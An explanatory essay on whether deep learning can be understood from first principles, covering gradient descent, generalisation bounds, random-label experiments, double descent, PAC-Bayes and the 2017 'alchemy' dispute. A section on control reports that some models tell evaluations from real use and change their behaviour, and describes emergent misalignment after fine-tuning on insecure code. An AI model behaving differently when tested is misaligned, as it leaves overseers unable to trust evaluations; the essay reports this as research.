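# Whether deep learning can be understood from first principles, and what that means for predicting and controlling advanced AI

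## What first-principles understanding of deep learning would be

In deep learning, engineers write a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called a neural network, and a training procedure that changes those numbers until the formula's outputs come close to a set of examples. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers are all made this way. Engineers don't write the rules that the resulting program follows, and they mostly find out what a network will do by training it and then testing it. Someone with a first-principles understanding could derive what a network will learn or do from its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, without a training run. People disagree about whether anyone can reach that understanding for the largest systems, and the answer affects how far people can predict and control advanced AI.

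### Training in miniature

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose someone wants to predict taxi fares and has a record of one ride, which covered 2 kilometres and cost 6 pounds. The model is the formula *fare = w × distance*. It has one parameter (also called a weight), the number *w*, which training will set. Training starts from an arbitrary guess, *w* = 1, so the model predicts 2 pounds for the recorded ride, 4 pounds too low.

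The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. Here it is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², which equals 16 at the start. Gradient descent is the learning rule that lowers the loss. It uses the slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as *w* changes, to move *w* a small step downhill. For this loss the slope is 8*w* − 24, or −16 at the start. The learning rate, which scales the step, is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting the engineer chooses before training. Here it is 0.1. The first step moves *w* to 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The slope there is −3.2, so the second step moves *w* to 2.92.

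| | *w* | Predicted fare for 2 km | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2.00 | 16 |
| After step 1 | 2.6 | 5.20 | 0.64 |
| After step 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 |

Full first-principles understanding of this one-parameter model means being able to derive how training will go without running it. Each step multiplies the gap between *w* and 3 by 1 − 8 × 0.1, which is 0.2, so after *t* steps *w* = 3 − 2 × 0.2^*t*. We can use this formula to calculate the result of step fifty without working through the first forty-nine. The same algebra shows that with a learning rate above 0.25, every step moves *w* further from 3 and training diverges, which someone who had only watched the two steps would be unlikely to guess.

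Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. The trained model predicts a fare of 14.60 pounds for a 5-kilometre ride. If the taxi firm charges 3 pounds per kilometre, the true fare is 15 pounds and the model has generalised well. But a firm that charges a flat 4 pounds plus 1 pound per kilometre would also have charged 6 pounds for the recorded ride, and it would charge only 9 pounds for the longer one. The training data fits both firms, and the model's prediction is close to the first firm's fare because its formula has no room for a flat charge. Inductive bias is this tendency of a learning system to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Engineers check how well a model generalises by measuring the test loss, which is the loss on data kept out of training. For the 5-kilometre ride, the test loss would be 0.16 with the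 first firm and 31.36 with the second.

A real network is trained by the same procedure on a much larger scale. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple curved function and passes the output on. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) defines the loss as the average error over all the training examples. Each step of the usual learning rule estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of those examples. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen) puts the number of parameters in the millions, if not trillions.

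### Nothing hidden, and still hard to predict

We know all the ingredients that determine the outcome of deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists them: the architecture, the data, the objective, and the update rule with its starting point. Engineers specify each of these, and they can record every weight, intermediate value and gradient during training. Scientists who study ecosystems or brains have to infer the governing rules from observations, whereas the rules of deep learning are written in its code. Deep learning is still hard to understand because a large number of parameters influence one another at each step, the relations between them are nonlinear, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data.

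Nguyen infers from this that when people fail to predict a neural network, it must be because they can't follow what its equations imply, since the network is its equations. In most sciences, a prediction can also fail because the theorist's equations don't match the object. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the resulting research as a strange science, in which people study a formal system as if it were a natural one, by observing it and then proposing and refuting conjectures.

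*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) traces the complexity of trained networks to the world that their data describe. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet training leaves it with millions of weights. Students can understand the code in an ordinary course, but nobody can say in any useful detail how the weights tell a cat from a dog. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has a red one. No short formula generates facts like these, so a network that handles them has to store them somehow. Games differ in whether we know short rules for playing them well. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found a compact rule for judging a position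 in Go.

If that argument is right, no short theory can contain everything a large network has learned. A theory would have to take the data as an input or describe only certain features of the outcome. This limits compact descriptions of a trained network's contents much more than compact descriptions of how learning proceeds. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the learning process for this reason, though they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing the trained network.

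### Three achievements that go by the name of understanding

Much of the disagreement about whether people "understand" deep learning comes from using that word for different achievements. The taxi model can illustrate each of them.

The formula for *w* is derived from the ingredients of training alone, and the same algebra covers learning rates and starting guesses that nobody has tried. For large networks, only a few scattered results of this kind exist. Nguyen's main example is a set of calculations for infinitely wide networks, which researchers can use to predict how the best learning rate changes with a model's size.

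An empirical law is a regularity found by measurement. Suppose an observer who knows no calculus trains the taxi model many times and notices that the loss falls 25-fold at every step. That observer can forecast the loss at step ten as accurately as anyone, but the forecast can fail when the setup changes. At a learning rate of 0.2 the loss falls less than threefold per step, and at 0.3 it nearly doubles. The observer could not have predicted either result from the original measurements. The best-known empirical laws in deep learning are scaling laws, which relate test loss to model size, amount of data or computing power. Nguyen notes that they have held across many orders of magnitude. They are very useful in practice, even without a derivation, because developers can estimate the final loss before they pay for a large run.

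Reverse-engineering starts instead with a trained network. Someone who inspects the taxi model and sees that it multiplies the distance by 2.92 can conclude that 2.92 is a price per kilometre. That person can predict the model's answer for any distance and see that the model has no flat charge, but still can't explain why training arrived at 2.92. For large networks this work is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the features and computations inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a demanding standard for success: knowledge of the mechanisms should let people predict what the network does, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. The field is still some way from meeting that standard. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), methods for explaining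 the internals of networks have lagged behind the growth in networks' capabilities.

These achievements can help one another, but they meet different needs. A developer deciding whether to start a training run has no trained network to inspect yet, and someone inspecting a trained network learns little from a law about its loss. "First-principles understanding" refers only to derivation.

### Four demands on a theory

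It also matters what the understanding is supposed to deliver. Here are four things that one could ask for, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Predict the loss that a training run will reach.
2. Predict the model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when it tries, as measured on tasks.
3. Predict its behaviour in situations unlike those in training.
4. Choose the training that will yield a wanted behaviour.

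None of these requires predicting the exact final weights, which may well be too much to expect. Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks and found that minute differences in the starting weights can lead to different final weights, even when every source of randomness is controlled. However, different weights can compute the same function, so a theory could fail to predict the weights and still predict what the network does. Ly and Gong found that some of the unpredictability does carry over into behaviour.

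Predicting a language model's loss isn't enough to predict its capabilities, because the loss combines performance on everything in the data. It covers every word of the test text, and very little of that text requires, say, long multiplication. Still, scores on ordinary tests can be quite consistent between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models, with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) at each model size. On four standard tasks, models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

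Models trained on the same data can perform almost identically on familiar inputs but very differently on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to probe their grasp of grammar, including pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

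BERT is small and old by current standards, and larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models' word predictions differ from seed to seed. Only the larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training. The spread among the BERT copies may therefore not be a permanent feature of deep learning. But the models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so agreement is least reliable where training data are sparse. Such cases are also hard to define, because, as Nguyen points out, no robust general criterion exists for when an input counts as unlike the training data.

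For control, predicting behaviour in new situations and choosing the right training matter more than the other two demands. A forecast of the loss helps a developer to budget, and a forecast of capabilities shows what a model could do, including what harm it could cause. Neither shows the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Developers can test for these, but they can't test every situation in which people will use the model, and testing may itself change the behaviour. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the report's finding that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour in response. Good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence of how such a model will behave in real use. The same report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes how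 models acquire capabilities and behaviours as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

Choosing the training matters because developers control models mainly through training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *You Are What You Eat* that most techniques for making a model do what people want work by shaping its training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines its behaviour, but developers understand these links poorly. The paper compares AI development to industrial chemistry, with the difference that AI engineers can aim for a test loss but don't know the model's other properties in advance.

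Choosing training data by intuition can have very unexpected results, as a well-known case shows. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (gave already trained models a further, narrower round of training) on computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on a wide range of subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappears when the same code is framed as material for a security course, even though the text is nearly identical. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why such narrow training has such broad effects as an open question.

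People can sometimes control a model's behaviour without a full theory. The persona study identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. But this was one known failure, which other researchers had discovered by accident after training a model and observing it. With a theory that met the fourth demand, researchers could have predicted the danger beforehand.

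### Averages and guarantees

Each of these predictions can come in two strengths, as an average-case prediction or as a worst-case guarantee. An engineer who knows that the passengers in an office lift weigh 300 kilograms in total on an average trip can forecast the electricity bill. But that average is useless for choosing the cable, which has to hold the heaviest group that could squeeze in.

Training loss is an average, so we could predict it perfectly and still not know how bad the model's worst answer would be. Simon and colleagues say that the research they favour prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. This is surely the right priority for much of engineering, such as picking a learning rate, where average performance is what matters. Many safety questions depend more on the worst case. A model that does something dangerous in one conversation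 out of a million can look safe on average, but a service that handles a billion conversations would still see about a thousand dangerous ones.

Researchers can already prove some narrow guarantees about neural networks. Certified robustness, for example, is a proof that no change to a given input below a stated size will alter the network's answer. Such a proof might show that faint speckling of a photograph won't change the label. Nguyen notes that these methods either are hard to scale to modern architectures or apply only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

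Certified robustness also depends partly on chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether, among networks that differ only in their random seed, those with the best certified robustness on one test set keep their advantage on another. They did for images of handwritten digits, where the correlation between the two sets never fell below 96.6%, but for a dataset called Mars Frost it fell as low as 31.1%. Every individual proof remains valid when the correlation is low, but a good score on one batch of inputs is then a poor predictor of how many proofs will succeed on the next.

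A guarantee also has to be tight enough to act on. Knowing that the load in an office lift will never exceed a thousand tonnes doesn't help anyone decide which cable to buy.

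## How classical learning theory failed on neural networks, 1984–2019

Theorists could prove guarantees about learning systems in advance long before the deep learning boom. Statistical learning theory grew out of a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and out of Valiant's *A theory of the learnable* (1984). Its main results are upper limits, or bounds, on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For neural networks, these bounds turned out to be true but far too loose to be useful.

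### How a bound works

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates classical learning theory with a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango will be good. The shopper has a record of mangoes already eaten. Each mango is a point on a square, and a model divides the square into a good region and a bad one. If every division is allowed, some will fit the record perfectly and be wrong about all other mangoes. The shopper therefore chooses from a restricted model class, such as all divisions by a straight line. A neural network's model class contains every function that some setting of its weights can produce.

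Theorists assume that training examples and new examples come independently from the same source. For a single model chosen in advance, the training error is then a good estimate of the error on new data, much as a poll of a thousand voters is a good estimate of an election result. But training picks a model because it fits the data, and in a large enough class of models, some model will fit by luck. Theorists therefore try to prove that the two errors are close for every model in the class at once, so that they are close for whichever model training picks. This property is called uniform convergence.

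Uniform convergence holds for a class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures the class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three mangoes into good and bad in all eight ways (unless the three lie in a row), but no four can be split in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute, since the curves sin(*αx*) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

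Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the usual form of the bound. With high probability,

error on new data ≤ training error + constant × √(*d* ln *n* / *n*),

where *d* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of examples. Set the constant to 1 for illustration. With straight lines and 50,000 mangoes, the last term is about 0.025, so a model that is wrong about 4% of the training mangoes will probably be wrong about no more than 6.5% of new ones. With a VC dimension of a million and the same 50,000 examples, the last term is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Getting the term down to 0.1 would take about two billion examples.

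Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by how well a class can fit coin flips. Give each example *x*ᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model *h* in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the result over many sets of flips:

Rademacher complexity = average over σ of [ max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ) ].

A class with a single model scores 0, and a class that can match any set of flips scores 1. The bound adds twice this score to the training error, so it is also vacuous for a class that can fit pure noise.

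These results supported the practical advice to keep the model class small or to give up some fit for simplicity. A class that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large fits noise, so a graph of test error against model size should be U-shaped. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used this trade-off to argue that general-purpose neural networks were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception. They were completely wrong, as *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts.

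### Networks that memorise noise

By the mid-2010s, networks with far more weights than training examples were generalising well. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of this puzzle back to at least 1996. Classical theory could still have explained the puzzle if training only ever reached a small, simple part of the model class, because a bound for that part might be tight.

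*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea by training networks on random labels. The researchers used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. They then trained standard networks without changing any hyperparameters. Two were small versions of the image-recognition networks Inception and AlexNet, and the others were plain networks with one or three hidden layers. All of them reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

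| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation (a step that rescales values between layers) | 1.65 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
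| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and inevitably did no better than chance on the test photographs. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

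When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the rest. Even training on entirely random labels can teach a network something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this pretraining sometimes helps and sometimes hurts when the network later trains on fresh images.

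Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* weights to fit any labels on *n* examples, where *d* is now the number of values in each input. For their CIFAR10 images, that comes to 102,352 weights, and the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

Regularisation, which means techniques that push training towards simpler models, clearly helps these networks generalise, but it can't be the main reason they do. The researchers switched off three such techniques: weight decay, which penalises large weights; data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images; and dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet it fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, a serious loss but still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Regularisation also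 didn't reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them on CIFAR10.

### What the experiment rules out

Take any bound that depends only on the model class, the images and the number of examples. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. The bound has to hold whatever the labels are, including random ones.
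2. On random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so the bound on the gap must be at least 90 points.
3. Switching to the true labels changes neither the class, nor the images, nor the number of examples, so the bound stays the same.
4. The actual gap on the true labels is about 14 points. A bound that can't go below 90 can't explain it.

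Counting only the models that training can reach doesn't help, because training reached the memorising networks too. Uniform stability, a measure of how much a learning algorithm's output depends on any one training example, doesn't help either, because it is also independent of the labels. The explanation for why networks generalise must therefore involve the data.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a simple model class. A complex class can still do very well on some sources. The classical results don't explain why neural networks do so well on photographs.

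### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists responded with bounds that depend partly on the data, through properties of the trained weights such as their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether these bounds at least shrink as training data grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two prominent bounds grew almost fivefold. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples.

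Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any more refined use of uniform convergence could succeed. They applied it only to the models that training produces on a given kind of data, all of which have tiny test errors. Any smaller class would no longer cover the trained model. They proved that even for this class, the resulting bound can be nearly vacuous.

Each input in that case has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label, and a huge number of random noise coordinates. Gradient descent learns the signal but also adds each training example's noise to the weights. With the paper's constants, the signal adds 4 to the correct label's score on any example. On a training example, the stored noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain that example's own noise. On a new example it adds almost nothing, so the model classifies both correctly. Reversing the noise in every training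 example while keeping the signal and label changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, and the model gets every one of these examples wrong.

Reversed noise is just as likely as the original noise, so this bad dataset is an ordinary sample. Uniform convergence lets theorists set aside a small fraction of unlucky samples, but they must set aside the same samples for every model, and each model has its own bad dataset. The bound therefore comes out close to 1 even though the real error is close to 0.

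A similar thing happened with a neural network that learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other, in 1,000 dimensions. It did well on new points. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the opposite sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities around the training points. The irregularities hardly affect accuracy on new data, but they make the bound useless.

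The result comes from examples built to show the failure, and it doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation. It applies only to bounds that limit error in both directions, though nearly all existing bounds do. It's strong evidence against relying on one proof technique, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of theory.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal (2019) found that test error does not always follow the U-shaped curve. They enlarged models past the size at which the models could just fit the training data perfectly. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, test error fell, rose towards that size as the textbooks predicted, and then fell again, even below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. An engineer who trusted the textbook curve would have stopped at the first minimum and missed the better, larger models.

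Near the peak, few parameter settings fit the data perfectly, so training must end at one of them, even if the fit is contorted. A larger model has many perfect fits, so training can end at a smoother one. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that, in linear models, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. They had also found that small weights do not reliably predict good generalisation. When they preprocessed the MNIST images, the size of the solution rose from 220 to 390, but its test error halved.

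Double descent also occurs outside deep learning. Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. Curth and colleagues (2023) argue that properly counting effective parameters restores the familiar U-shaped error curve for several other methods, though they don't address deep networks.

### Counting bits instead of functions

Wilson's main reply to the random-label experiment is that a suitable theory already existed. PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, don't penalise a class for being large. In the simplest version of the idea, one assigns every possible model *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

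error on new data ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* ).

PAC-Bayes proper extends this from single models to distributions over models. Models with a high weight get a tight bound, and the class can include a vast number of low-weight models without loosening it. Researchers often give more weight to models that compress into short files, which makes ln(1/*P*(*h*)) roughly 0.69 times the file's length in bits. The following values are for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

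| Trained model | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million weights, stored uncompressed | 39 million | 16 |
| Any model that has memorised 50,000 random labels | at least 166,000 | at least 1.07 |
| A model that compresses to one kilobyte | 8,000 | 0.24 |

As the middle row shows, the argument from random labels doesn't rule out this approach, because the bound depends on what the network learned. Random labels can't be compressed, so a network that has memorised them can't be either, and its bound is vacuous. A network that has found a real pattern may compress well, so its bound can be different.

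Researchers have calculated such bounds for real networks. As Wilson reports, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained a non-vacuous bound for networks trained on real MNIST labels and a vacuous one for networks trained on noisy labels. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) proved with 95% confidence that a CIFAR10 model with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of new images. Later bounds cover language models with billions of parameters, and some get tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can be compressed into less space.

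Nagarajan and Kolter objected in 2019 that the non-vacuous bounds of the time applied to compressed or otherwise altered networks, not to the networks that gradient descent produced. Wilson answers that the compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals and the newest language-model bounds don't depend on this kind of compression.

### Is deep learning "not so mysterious"?

Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. The key idea is a soft inductive bias. The taxi model has a hard bias because it can't include a flat charge. A model with a soft bias could include one, along with a hundred other terms, but would use them only if it needed them to fit the data.

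Wilson demonstrates this with a polynomial that has terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that increases with the power. The polynomial uses low powers to fit data that follow a simple curve, and generalises, but it uses the high powers to memorise noise. A polynomial can therefore show the same behaviour that seemed strange in neural networks. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, also reproduce the results with partly randomised CIFAR10 labels.

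Nobody writes such a penalty into a neural network, so the bias towards simplicity must come from somewhere else. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way. He says it is still an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simplicity.

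Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation has a gap, because it uses "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. Those theorems connect the simplicity of a whole model class to a small difference between training and test error, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of individual models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. A PAC-Bayes bound is always valid, but it is small only when some model that fits the data is also compressible. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise describes expected error as smaller when the learner's built-in biases match the data. Why they match photographs and text also needs explaining, since by the no-free-lunch theorems no set of biases suits every possible problem.

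Another difficulty is that a model's compressed length depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson replies that a translator between two programming languages takes up only kilobytes, which is trivial next to terabytes of training data. This is convincing for large language models but less so for 50,000 images, where a single kilobyte accounts for the entire 24-point margin in the table above. Wilson makes a good case that generalisation in deep learning doesn't conflict with established theory, but he doesn't derive from first principles why training on real data finds compressible solutions.

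### Whether the bounds predict anything before training

An engineer can calculate a VC bound before training, from the network's design and the number of examples, but for large networks the bound is vacuous. The PAC-Bayes bounds that aren't vacuous can be calculated only from the trained model. Wilson's method is to train the network, measure its training loss and the size of the saved file, and put both numbers into the formula.

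By then the developer could test the model on fresh images. With 10,000 of them, by the same mathematics, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. That margin is much tighter than the PAC-Bayes margins in the table. The PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore mostly useful for explaining why a model generalises. Using them to forecast the loss of a planned run would require knowing in advance how well the network will fit its data and how far it will compress.

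All these bounds also concern only average error on data from the same source as the training set, so even a perfectly tight bound could not have shown which of the hundred BERT copies would fail on unfamiliar sentences.

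## The dispute over whether machine learning is alchemy, 2017–2019

While theorists struggled with loose bounds, engineers went on improving networks by trial and error. This made some researchers uneasy, and a public argument began at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. On 5 December, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award there for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had published ten years earlier, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

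### Rahimi's complaint

Rahimi meant the comparison partly as a compliment. Alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports. Machine-learning researchers had similarly built programs that could recognise voices and beat human Go players. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern health care and public debate.

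Several of the technical examples in the speech concerned the fragility of gradient descent. A colleague's training runs had failed after someone changed how a software package rounds numbers. In two other cases, from bug reports for TensorFlow, Google's software for building networks, training reached a very different solution because the computer had added the same numbers in a different order. On a small two-layer network, gradient descent stalled before reaching a minimum.

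Six days later, Rahimi and Recht corrected some of this evidence in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The rounding failure was an ordinary software bug. The colleague was using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps a running average of the squared slopes and divides each step by its square root. With a setting of 0.999, Adam keeps 99.9% of the old average at every step and adds 0.1% of the new value. The software had rounded 0.999 up to 1, so no new values entered the average, and Adam divided by zero.

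The two-layer example held up better. Another colleague had said its condition number of 10²⁰ seemed high, but Rahimi and Recht found similar behaviour at 10⁵. The condition number compares a problem's most sensitive direction with its least sensitive one. A high value slows gradient descent. Suppose the taxi model had a second weight whose slope was 100,000 times shallower. At a learning rate of 0.1, the original weight closes 80% of its gap at each step, while the second would need about 87,000 steps to close half of its gap. A much higher learning rate wouldn't help, because the original weight diverges above 0.25.

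Rahimi and Recht also suggested that gradient descent seems to work so well because practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or a close relative can train it. The designs that survive are therefore suited to it. On those designs, a faster method can reach a low training error sooner and still do worse on test data. If Rahimi and Recht are right, a theory of gradient descent alone can't fully explain deep learning's success, because engineers' choices also contribute to it.

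They asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems". By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like those in which physicists control everything except the thing they are studying. They complained that empirical work in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks. Live Science reports that in 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and check whether it still works. Rahimi had found that many algorithms contained useless additions and often worked better without them.

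### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, published the day after the speech, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and had helped invent the networks that made deep learning famous in image recognition. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He likened criticising deep learning researchers for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt for not having produced Sadi Carnot's theory of the steam engine.

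LeCun also thought this attitude had done damage before. He wrote that machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. In his account, they preferred methods with proofs, such as random features, the subject of the prize-winning paper. He compared this to looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. This history leaves out other reasons for the neglect. In the 1990s, networks also lacked the data and computing power that later let them clearly beat their rivals.

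In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up the field and said that "math for math's sake" would not help. He described the problem as one of teaching. People like LeCun had built good intuitions by running many experiments, but newcomers couldn't acquire those intuitions because researchers talked about entire models instead of small building blocks.

LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. Synced quotes him comparing the situation to the three-body problem in astronomy and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, where physicists know the equations but have no general formula for the solutions. The comparison is good, but astronomers without a formula can still simulate the Sun, Earth and Moon to predict their positions decades ahead. Simulating a training run exactly means carrying it out,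 so engineers can't use simulation to learn the result in advance.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, defended searching under the street light in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed with LeCun about people who have a practical goal, but argued that people who want to understand the terrain can sensibly start where they see best and work outwards. Barak also compared early cryptography to alchemy, before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theory. A field that resembles alchemy therefore needn't remain that way.

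### The explanation of batch normalisation

Rahimi's best-known example, batch normalisation, is a good test of the two positions. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced this method of rescaling the values that pass between a network's layers. Suppose one unit in a layer outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four images in a small batch. Batch normalisation subtracts the average, 5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It then multiplies the results by one trainable number and adds another, so the network can undo the rescaling if that lowers the loss. An image-recognition network with batch normalisation matched the original network's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

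Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers before it, but those outputs change as the earlier layers learn, so it has to keep readjusting. Batch normalisation was supposed to help by keeping each layer's inputs steady. Rahimi complained that nobody had defined this shift or shown that reducing it speeds up training.

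The complaint about the definition was a little unfair, because Ioffe and Szegedy do define the shift in words, as the change in the distribution of a network's internal values caused by changes in its weights. But the definition doesn't specify how to measure the change or how much of it is harmful. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) judged the key terms too vague for the claim to be clearly true or false, and quoted a later paper that presented the claim as "well-known". They also admitted that they had passed off speculation as explanation themselves.

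In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi had asked for. They trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR10 in three versions, one plain, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched each unit's values by amounts that changed at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less steady than in the plain network. If batch normalisation helped by keeping those inputs steady, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

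Because averages and spreads might be the wrong measure of the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes once the layers before it have been updated. Batch normalisation often made this change larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradient barely changed without batch normalisation. With it, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, but the network still trained far better.

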